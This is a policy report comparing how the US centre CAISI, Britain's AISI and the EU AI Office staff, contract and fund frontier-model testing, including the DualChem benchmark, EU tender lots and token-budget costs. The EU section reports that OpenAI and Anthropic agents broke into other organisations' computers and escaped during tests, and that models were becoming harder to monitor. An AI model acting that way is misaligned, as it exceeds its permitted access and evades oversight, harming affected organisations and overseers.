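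The centre has changed leaders often. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run the centre as well. AISI also changed leaders in 2026, but it has far more staff to maintain its methods and its contacts with developers during a transition.

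### Experts from other agencies and from Britain

CAISSI needs fewer specialists of its own if other agencies will lend theirs. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks
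- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute expertise and equipment, develop tests together and run joint exercises in which they try to misuse a model. In a test of nuclear risk, for example, CAISI's engineers could run the model while weapons physicists wrote the questions and judged the answers. CAISI could not do this alone even with a much larger budget, because much of the knowledge is classified and the people who have it work at the weapons laboratories.

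Much of this capacity is in-house for the federal government as a whole, so CAISI's budget understates what the United States can put into a test. However, outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, so many of the laboratories' scientists are not public employees.

CAISI, however, borrows its experts from other agencies. It can't order another agency's physicists to drop their own work when a developer offers a model for two weeks before release. Agencies can also deal with developers directly. In 2025 Anthropic and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories announced that they had built a filter together to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Belonging to a taskforce doesn't guarantee access to a model either, and some federal agencies had no access to Anthropic's Mythos.

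CAISI most needs in-house staff who can get the best performance out of a model. A physicist can tell that an answer is wrong, but only an experienced AI engineer can tell whether the model would have answered correctly with better prompts or tools. Few other agencies employ such engineers, so CAISI needs a permanent core of them, however many physicists and chemists it can call on.

CAISI also shares work with AISI. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings a week after its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. The first was a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average,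 while Kimi K3 never did. The second was an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes had to write few new tests for this, because a university had built the benchmark and AISI had developed the network. Sharing tests helps a small centre respond quickly, but a mistake in a shared test could mislead both governments.

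### Voluntary access and the June 2026 order

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the centre access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the centre and AISI jointly tested one model from each company before release and published the results. The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI, like AISI, depends on the companies' goodwill. They have had some effect, since Anthropic restructured part of its defences after tests by the two institutes.

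On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a second route for testing. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, developers may choose to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before they give other partners access. Thirty days would be enough for most of the tests AISI has described, including some that take several weeks, but that is the maximum, and a developer could offer much less.

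The order gives the leading role to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Giving the NSA this role makes sense for cyber risks because it knows far more than CAISI about how states attack computer networks. Classified testing can also use information about real attacks that no public benchmark could include.

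The disadvantage is that fewer people can use or check the results. The NSA's director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Developers can fix a weakness in their safeguards only if they know about it, and some of the clearest benefits of AISI's tests have come from telling them. The White House completed its framework for voluntary testing in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

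### DualChem and the partnership with Scale AI

CAISSI also works with private partners. In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models, announced a cooperative research agreement with the centre. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise to joint research but may not pay its partner. The first result was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale published in October 2026.

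DualChem has 600 realistic questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals. Their purpose is ambiguous, because a useful answer could help somebody make a valuable material or a dangerous one. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. The table shows how the partners divided the work, according to Scale's staff in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

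| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | The government, after Scale asked which area of national security to start with |
| Designing the test | Scale, working alongside CAISSI, with experts who selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level training |
| Running the test | Scale, on about 30 frontier models |
| Keeping the questions secret | Scale says they are not public, but it is unclear whether CAISSI has its own copy |
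| Interpreting the results and setting policy | The government, in Scale's view |

Models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Their assessments of which questions were dangerous often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Scale found no tendency for models to refuse most often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although it had expected one.

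Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the company wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice. A score on a list of questions gives only indirect evidence of that. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model gets each one right two-thirds of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get the whole procedure right less than 2 percent of the time. But a novice could ask again, compare answers or notice that a step had failed, so the danger could be much greater than that figure suggests. Measuring how much the model helps would take a human uplift study. CAISSI is working on this method, and in November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

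Scale also has commercial interests in the industry, since it built its business on selling training data to AI developers. In June 2025 Meta, one of the companies in the White House accord, bought 49 percent of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Meta's stake carries no votes, and nothing suggests that the deal affected DualChem. But a company in Scale's position could gain from helping a customer do well on the test, for instance by selling it training data that resembled the secret questions. CAISSI could guard against this by keeping some questions that Scale had never seen.

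CAISI does not pay Scale under a procurement contract, so the federal policy on critical functions does not require the centre to keep enough staff to check Scale's methods or continue the work without Scale. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. That would give a small centre many tests quickly, but could also leave it dependent on Scale if only Scale's staff knew how the tests worked. CAISI is in the best position to ask for the test questions, marking guides and full records now, while Scale still hopes to build more tests for the government.

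CAISI could also run DualChem itself on unreleased models and have chemists from the TRAINS agencies interpret the answers, so that it would depend on Scale only for the tool.

NIST also lists a CAISI agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and another to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI models that federal agencies buy. Each partnership adds to what the centre can do, but someone on its small staff has to manage it.

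### Closer control by the White House

When a government employs its evaluators, its leaders can choose who runs the team, which models it tests and what it publishes. They can use that control to demand a better test or to withhold an awkward result. A president can't fire the director of an outside evaluator, although that evaluator may depend on a developer's money.

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Trump's order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 30 June, asking it to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers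 and that the NSA and the centre could work together.

The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July and its joint work on Kimi K3 six days later. It assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It has also issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

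All three assessments were of Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's output does not appear to include a full assessment of an American model since late 2024, so the pause may have prolonged an existing gap. The imbalance has practical causes. Anyone can download most leading Chinese models, whereas the centre needs permission to test an unreleased American one and has to protect the company's secrets. But it is also easier for a government to publish weaknesses in a rival country's models than in those of its own companies.

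The centre found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had similar overall abilities to an OpenAI model released the previous December, and that its cyber abilities matched those of an Anthropic model from February. An administration that wanted to play down Chinese progress would have had little reason to publish this, so the published assessments do not look like propaganda. Because outsiders can check published results, the greater danger is that others are selectively withheld without their knowledge.

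In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. The next month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

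Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. The change followed the loss of two directors and the pause in reports, which gives them some grounds for concern. Informal reporting makes the problem worse because it leaves no clear record of who approved or changed a finding. The Brennan Center, a policy institute focused on democracy, had already argued in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests undermined trust in federal oversight of AI.

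Others think the centre could gain influence and money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A small unit inside a measurement laboratory may struggle to get its warnings read, whereas AISI benefits from its direct line to the prime minister. Kratsios has also told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). But in November, about seven months after Lutnick's invitation, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million.

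Both effects could occur together, with the centre's warnings reaching the president sooner and the public later or never. Outsiders will find it hard to observe the centre's influence but easier to test its independence. If its published assessment of an American model embarrassed the administration or a favoured company, the critics' case would be much weaker.

Political control also affects oversight of the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord. The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord. CAISI would be the obvious body to recheck the auditors' tests, but it would need many more engineers and the freedom to report poor audits.

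### Proposals for a larger and more secure centre

In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The table compares these sums with current spending.

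| | Approximate amount per year | Total over six years |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's allocation in 2026 | $10 million | $60 million |
| House bill | $20 million | $120 million |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | $600 million |
| AISI's budget before its October increase | $80 million | $480 million |

An authorisation only sets how much Congress may provide, and it would still have to approve the money each year. The bill will also lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Obernolte later repeated that the centre probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would be slightly more than AISI's budget in mid-2026, but probably less than its budget once it receives its extra £120 million.

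The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew that one too. The limit could matter as much as the budget, because a centre with plenty of money but few permitted hires would have to spend it on contractors. It would then need more in-house experts than the limit allows to supervise those contractors.

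A law would keep officials from closing the centre overnight, as they did with 18F, a government software team. It would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director or keeping reports secret. Congress could also give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results, with a classified version for lawmakers when publication would help attackers.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may sincerely want a competent tester and also prefer one federal centre to dozens of state laws. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a wider bill that would establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws. Supporters may therefore have to decide whether a stronger centre is worth the loss of state rules that developers must obey, unlike CAISI's agreements.

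A national AI laboratory could offer better pay and more distance from politics. If a university or nonprofit ran it for the government, as with most national laboratories, its director would not be a political appointee. The sponsoring agency could still cut the laboratory's budget or refuse to publish its work. There is no agreed design, so any cost estimate is a guess. Annual spending at the Energy Department's laboratories ranges from tens of millions of dollars to billions. A laboratory that only tested models could be near the bottom of that range, but one that trained its own frontier models would cost far more.

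*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes moving some of the work outside government. The proposed body would accredit evaluators and help fund them, so that they depend less on the companies they examine. This could keep evaluations going if an administration lost interest in them. The body would still need its own experts to decide which evaluators to accredit, and the government would need people who could understand the evaluators' reports.

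The government could also keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies, such as an AI model that escapes its developer's control or suddenly proves able to attack power stations. Paying 100 specialists $1,500 a day for ten days of training a year would cost $1.5 million, before administration and security checks. Most of the benefit would come from preparing early, because security clearance can take months and an emergency may last days. Permanent staff would still have to keep the testing software ready and direct the reservists. Many of the best candidates would work for AI developers, so the government would need to decide in advance who could help with an emergency at their own company.

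## The European Union and contracted evaluations backed by legal powers

The European Union can force a developer to hand over a frontier model for testing, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do, but it has far fewer engineers than Britain to do the testing. It has hired outside organisations to build many of its evaluations, while its own officials decide what to demand from developers and whether to punish them.

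### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). It does this through its AI Office.

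These rules have applied since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, each stronger than the last:

- Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information, such as a developer's safety reports.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
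- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to follow the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept a developer's promises and make them legally binding.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act also applies the 3 percent limit to withholding information or refusing access, though Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for those offences.

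The powers are strongest once a model is on the market. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising a New York Times investigation, that the Act generally exempts testing before release. So although the EU has a right to access that AISI has to request, it may get that access later than AISI does.

### How the office has used its powers

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright.

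In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

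By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not yet used its power to evaluate a model in its most prominent case.

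That case may also test the limits of the law. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such escapes (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act doesn't apply, the EU's powers don't reach some of the most serious incidents so far.

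In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer could challenge a recall in the EU's courts, where the Commission would have to defend its evidence against the company's engineers. Its case would be weak if its officials couldn't explain how a contractor had run a test, or why a different prompt would not have changed the result. Legal powers therefore increase the need for technical staff, because a regulator, unlike an adviser, has to be able to prove its concerns.

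### Staff and hiring

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, but many of them do other work, such as promoting European AI. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people in the summer (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026).

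That is about two people for each of the more than 30 developers to supervise. The American office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people for a single manufacturer, and an expert panel still questioned whether the office had enough specialists.

The AI Office has nevertheless grown quickly by the Commission's standards. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, put its staff at around 85 in December 2024, with about 30 working on the Act. He wanted more than 200 people implementing the rules within a year.

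Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes why recruitment is hard. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax on their salaries, but leading AI companies offer several times as much, and rigid pay scales rule out a supplement like AISI's. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces pressure to balance nationalities. At least two people had left for AISI that year.

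Senior posts were especially slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 19 months later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). His duties include advising on model testing and evaluation.

The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in 2027, if the budget allows. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technology specialists, so only some of the new staff will be engineers. The specialists would develop and run tests, but they would start on one-year contracts that can be extended to no more than six years in total. Applicants also have to pass the EU's general multiple-choice test for contract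 staff, which is worse than AISI's take-home exercise for finding people who can test a model.

The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 because, in Christoph's summary, the Commission's planned staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. In a later open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the Act's strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check claims about evaluation results and the amount of computing power a model used.

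The figure of 160 is a judgement about workload from a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement. Nobody can measure the right number yet, because no regulator has done this job with a full team. But 160 doesn't look excessive. If half of them were engineers or scientists, the EU would still have fewer technical staff than AISI had in mid-2026.

Money is a smaller obstacle than politics. The Commission has proposed 2,500 new posts of all kinds at a cost of €1.4 billion over seven years, or at least €80,000 per post a year. At that rate, going from 40 people to 160 would add about €10 million a year, though specialists could cost more. But nine governments have urged the Commission to drop its hiring plan, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine EU countries urge Commission to scrap plan*. One German minister called the increase "out of touch with reality" when national governments were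 cutting their own spending.

### The €9.08 million tender

The Commission turned to contractors well before it could use its powers. In July 2025 it invited bids to help the AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models, with a deadline of 25 August, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the value as €9,080,000, divided into six lots:

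1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
2. cyberattacks
3. loss of human control
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI
6. software, cloud support and methods for testing models that work as agents

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling (FAR.AI, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The work will last three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the lot for harmful manipulation.

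If the Commission split the money evenly over three years, each lot would receive about €500,000 a year, perhaps enough for three or four experienced specialists. Six organisations share the CBRN lot. The six lots together would cost about €3 million a year, roughly 4 percent of AISI's budget in mid-2026. An uplift study with human participants could use up much of one lot's annual funding, so the Commission will probably have to choose which models to study this way.

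### What the contract can and cannot secure

The contractors on the five risk lots have similar tasks. The table lists these tasks from the European Commission's official tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and separates what a court could verify from what it probably could not.

| Task | Verifiable | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Hold workshops and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds | The workshops took place and the documents exist | The scenarios include the attack that matters most |
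| Develop new tests, private to the Commission | The tests exist and run on the agreed software | A high score means real danger, and nobody else has seen the questions |
| Add existing public tests | Each test works in the new system | The contractor chose the most informative tests |
| Write a standard procedure and reporting template | The documents exist | Following the procedure leads to a sound judgement |
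| Attack models and run uplift studies on request | Hours worked, number of participants, a report | The testers tried hard to make the model succeed |
| Brief the office regularly on new developments | Dates and number of briefings | The briefings include everything important |
| Supply software for testing agents (lot six) | The software passes an agreed trial | Another team could maintain it |

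The theory of incomplete contracts implies that the Commission should buy the software and some of the questions but run the attacks and uplift studies itself. Instead, the Commission has put test design and testing into the same contract lots, which gives contractors a reason to design tests that are cheap to run.

Thresholds raise a different problem because they determine how much danger the EU will tolerate. Under the American doctrine, that kind of choice belongs to officials. The tender requires contractors to run the workshops with the AI Office. But if the contractor's biologists propose a threshold and nobody at the office can suggest a better one, the officials' approval adds little.

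According to the notice, the tests will be "private to the Commission", but a contractor could keep a test secret and still own the code that runs it. The Commission's standard service contracts normally give the EU ownership of what a contractor produces and a licence to use what the contractor already had. SecureBio (2026) says it will write new evaluations and also supply existing ones, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge. The Commission could therefore own the new tests but depend on a licence for the old ones.

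Secrecy is also harder to enforce than ownership. A specialist who has written 200 questions for the Commission can't forget them when a developer asks for help with its own tests. If similar questions reached the developer, the leak would be very hard to prove.

Specialists often work for both regulators and regulated companies. SecureBio, for example, also works with Anthropic on biological risks. The Commission's standard contracts require a contractor to avoid and report conflicts of interest, and the Act requires experts who evaluate a model for the Commission to be independent of AI developers. The Commission would therefore have to decide whether SecureBio's work with Anthropic disqualified it from evaluating Anthropic's models.

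When QinetiQ had conflicts like this, Britain often made it separate its teams. A small nonprofit may have too few virologists to do that. The Commission could instead let SecureBio write the tests and have Commission staff run them on Anthropic's models, along with some questions that SecureBio had never seen. This would require staff who know how to run a biological evaluation.

### When the contracts end

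The CBRN contract is expected to end in early 2029. By then most of the tests from its first year will probably be out of date, since AISI's hardest cyber range lasted only a few months. The Commission will still have the older tests, but it will need the ability to make new ones, and the consortium's staff will have much of that ability.

If the AI Office has not learned how the tests work, it could be locked in to the consortium, as the British tax authority was to Capgemini. But the sums are far smaller, and the Commission could afford to pay both the consortium and its replacement for a few months during a handover.

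The Commission could reduce the risk while the contractors can still win more work. It could ask for their full records, then have its own engineers rerun a test without help before it makes the final payment. A court could then check the contractors' promise to transfer knowledge, which would otherwise be unverifiable. The office would also need to keep staff who had learned the system. Someone who joins in 2027 on a contract with a six-year limit must leave by 2033, so the office will need to train replacements before then.

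### Shared suppliers and shared blind spots

SecureBio describes the European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American centre now called CAISI. If SecureBio's experts overlook a route to a biological weapon, both the EU and the United States could miss it, and the agreement between their evaluations would make the findings look more reliable than they were.

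Suppose that each government has a probability p of missing a dangerous ability, and that r measures how strongly their errors are correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The probability that both miss it is

p² + rp(1 − p)

If each government has a 20 percent chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12 percent of the time. Nobody has measured this correlation for European and American evaluations. It may be lower than 0.5, because the national laboratories help CAISI with weapons expertise that SecureBio doesn't provide.

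Shared suppliers also have advantages. Governments can compare results more easily if they use the same test, and a correction that one government pays for can benefit the others. A supplier that has already worked for one government may also make fewer basic mistakes for the next. Having somebody else write part of each evaluation is a more sensible precaution than avoiding a good supplier because another government uses it. The EU could, for example, ask AISI, or a European laboratory with no role in the tender, to review the biological scenarios for gaps.

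FAR.AI's place in two lots creates a similar but smaller problem within the EU. Its engineers may use the same attacks when testing a model for weapons advice and for manipulation, and miss the same weaknesses in both tests.

### The scientific panel

The Act also gives the Commission a panel of outside scientists. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 and appoints members in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of an employer or a government. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries or certain associated ones, so up to 12 can come from elsewhere. The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began.

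The panel's greatest power is to issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which lets the office evaluate a model under Article 92. The panel could use an alert to draw attention to a danger that officials had missed or preferred to ignore. The Commission doesn't have to order an evaluation in response, but officials would have to explain why they had done nothing after their own scientific advisers warned them.

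The office can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. They would be useful for judging a contractor's scenarios or questioning an interpretation, which they could do without having built the test. They are less suited to weeks of engineering work, which many would have to fit around other jobs. If 20 members each gave ten days a year, the office would gain 200 days of expertise, about as much as one full-time employee provides, but across many more subjects.

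The panel could also help the office supervise its contractors, but the field is small, and some members may have colleagues at the organisations that won the tender or hope to work there. Declaring such ties would help the office choose reviewers, but the office would still need someone on its staff to make the choice and follow up the reviewers' criticisms.

### The case for hiring contractors

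Contracting gave the AI Office specialists sooner than recruitment did. Just over five months after the bidding deadline, FAR.AI announced that it had won the CBRN lot, whereas the lead scientific adviser was appointed 19 months after applications closed. The contractors could also start work six months before the office gained its powers. If the office had waited to hire its own biologists, cyberattack specialists and software engineers, it might have had no tests of its own when those powers took effect.

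A contract also avoids the citizenship rule. FAR.AI and SecureBio are both American organisations, so the Commission can use the skills of people it could not employ. This matters because some expertise is very rare. The office might need a specialist in radiological weapons for only a few weeks a year, which would give that person little reason to move to Brussels.

Outside evaluators may be less exposed to national politics too. Three-year contracts can outlast a change of government in a member state, and no minister can quietly replace the scientists in charge, whereas an American president can replace CAISI's director. The Commission is somewhat independent of any one government, but it has to consider 27 of them, as well as American anger over fines on technology companies. A contractor can report an unwelcome finding without worrying about those relationships, although it may worry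 about getting the next contract. It also can't make the Commission publish or act on the finding.

However, some of the pressure to contract is unrelated to the quality of the work. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology projects, funded the tender, while the governments' complaint about new posts concerned the Commission's administrative budget. The Commission may therefore find it easier to pay a contractor than an employee, even when the employee would do the job better.

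Supervising the contracts would take 12 people if the office gave each of the six lots two who could rerun the contractor's tests and write new ones. That is nearly a third of the safety unit, which also has to assess developers' replies and help investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

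## Computing power, model access and dependence on the companies overseen

To test a closed frontier model, engineers need computing power and the developer's permission to use the model. For most tests, the computing power costs less than the staff. Permission is harder to get, and in 2026 it depended on the US government as well as on the developers.

### How a small budget can hide a dangerous ability

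Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators often count it in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and stop each attempt at a fixed number to keep tests affordable. This limit did little harm when models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. Recent models can keep track of what they have tried and recover from mistakes, so they keep making progress for much longer.

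For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. An evaluator that capped attempts at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the difference as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. An agency that can afford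 only tests with low token limits would underestimate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

In AISI's data, every doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 5 points per doubling.

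Larger token budgets don't improve results on every test. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. An agency could therefore keep token limits low for some tests, but it would first have to try higher limits to find out which tests those are.

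AISI also found that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. It estimates millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. The week-long estimate is less certain. If a 40-hour task takes 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, it reaches a billion only if the one-hour task takes 25 million. AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, needed a budget of at least 30 million. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, however, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on software that would have taken an engineer weeks to write. An agency that budgets 2 billion tokens for a week-long task is probably being cautious.

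### What a test campaign costs

In the study with Irregular, AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average, or $0.20 per million tokens if every attempt used the full 50 million. Some presumably stopped early, so the real price per token was probably higher. Every attempt cost less than $60, which would be $1.20 per million tokens at the 50 million limit. The table uses $0.20 as a low price and $5 as a deliberately high one.

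| Campaign | Tokens | At $0.20 per million | At $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each, 50 million tokens per run | 50 billion | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| 20 week-long tasks, 10 runs each, 2 billion tokens per run | 400 billion | $80,000 | $2 million |
| Both campaigns for 12 models a year | 5.4 trillion | $1.1 million | $27 million |

Runs on AISI's hardest cyber range give more recent prices. At each model's median cost per run, 200 runs of similar difficulty would cost about $86,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $34,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests the low column is currently the better guide, although a few very expensive runs could raise the total.

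Staff cost far more. IFP, the think tank that wants a larger American centre, estimates that a technical employee on a salary of $195,200 costs the government about $350,000 a year in total. At the low price, the first campaign would cost about as much as ten days of that person's work, while the second campaign at the high price would cost as much as employing nearly six such people for a year.

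For a small agency, the price per token decides whether computing is a minor expense. CAISSI's $10 million allocation could easily cover the $1.1 million a year needed at the low price, but not the $27 million needed at the high one. IFP estimates that a fully equipped centre would need up to $84 million a year. It budgets 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for computing, or less than $6 million, which would be ample at the low price but cover only about a fifth of the testing at the high one. IFP may also have underestimated the staff needed, because it assumes that a finished test can last for many years, whereas AISI's hardest range lasted a few months.

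Better statistics can reduce the cost of testing models. Evaluators usually repeat every task the same number of times, even after the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes free AISI software that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. In an example with 200 questions and 10 attempts at each, it cut the number of attempts by 57 to 97 percent without changing the overall conclusions. The savings may be smaller in tests of dangerous abilities. The software is more cautious when a model almost always fails, because one rare success can matter a great deal.

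Irregular suggests another way to set a budget, which is to divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the token limit is so low that models rarely finish, falls as they begin to succeed, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. It also estimates what an attacker would have to spend. A government might worry more about an attack that costs $500 per success than one that costs $5 million, even if the model can carry out both.

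An agency with plenty of money can still run out of time to test a model before its release. To use 50 billion tokens in a week, testers would need the model to process about 83,000 tokens every second, and the developer decides how much of its capacity to set aside for them.

### Tests that need the state's own hardware

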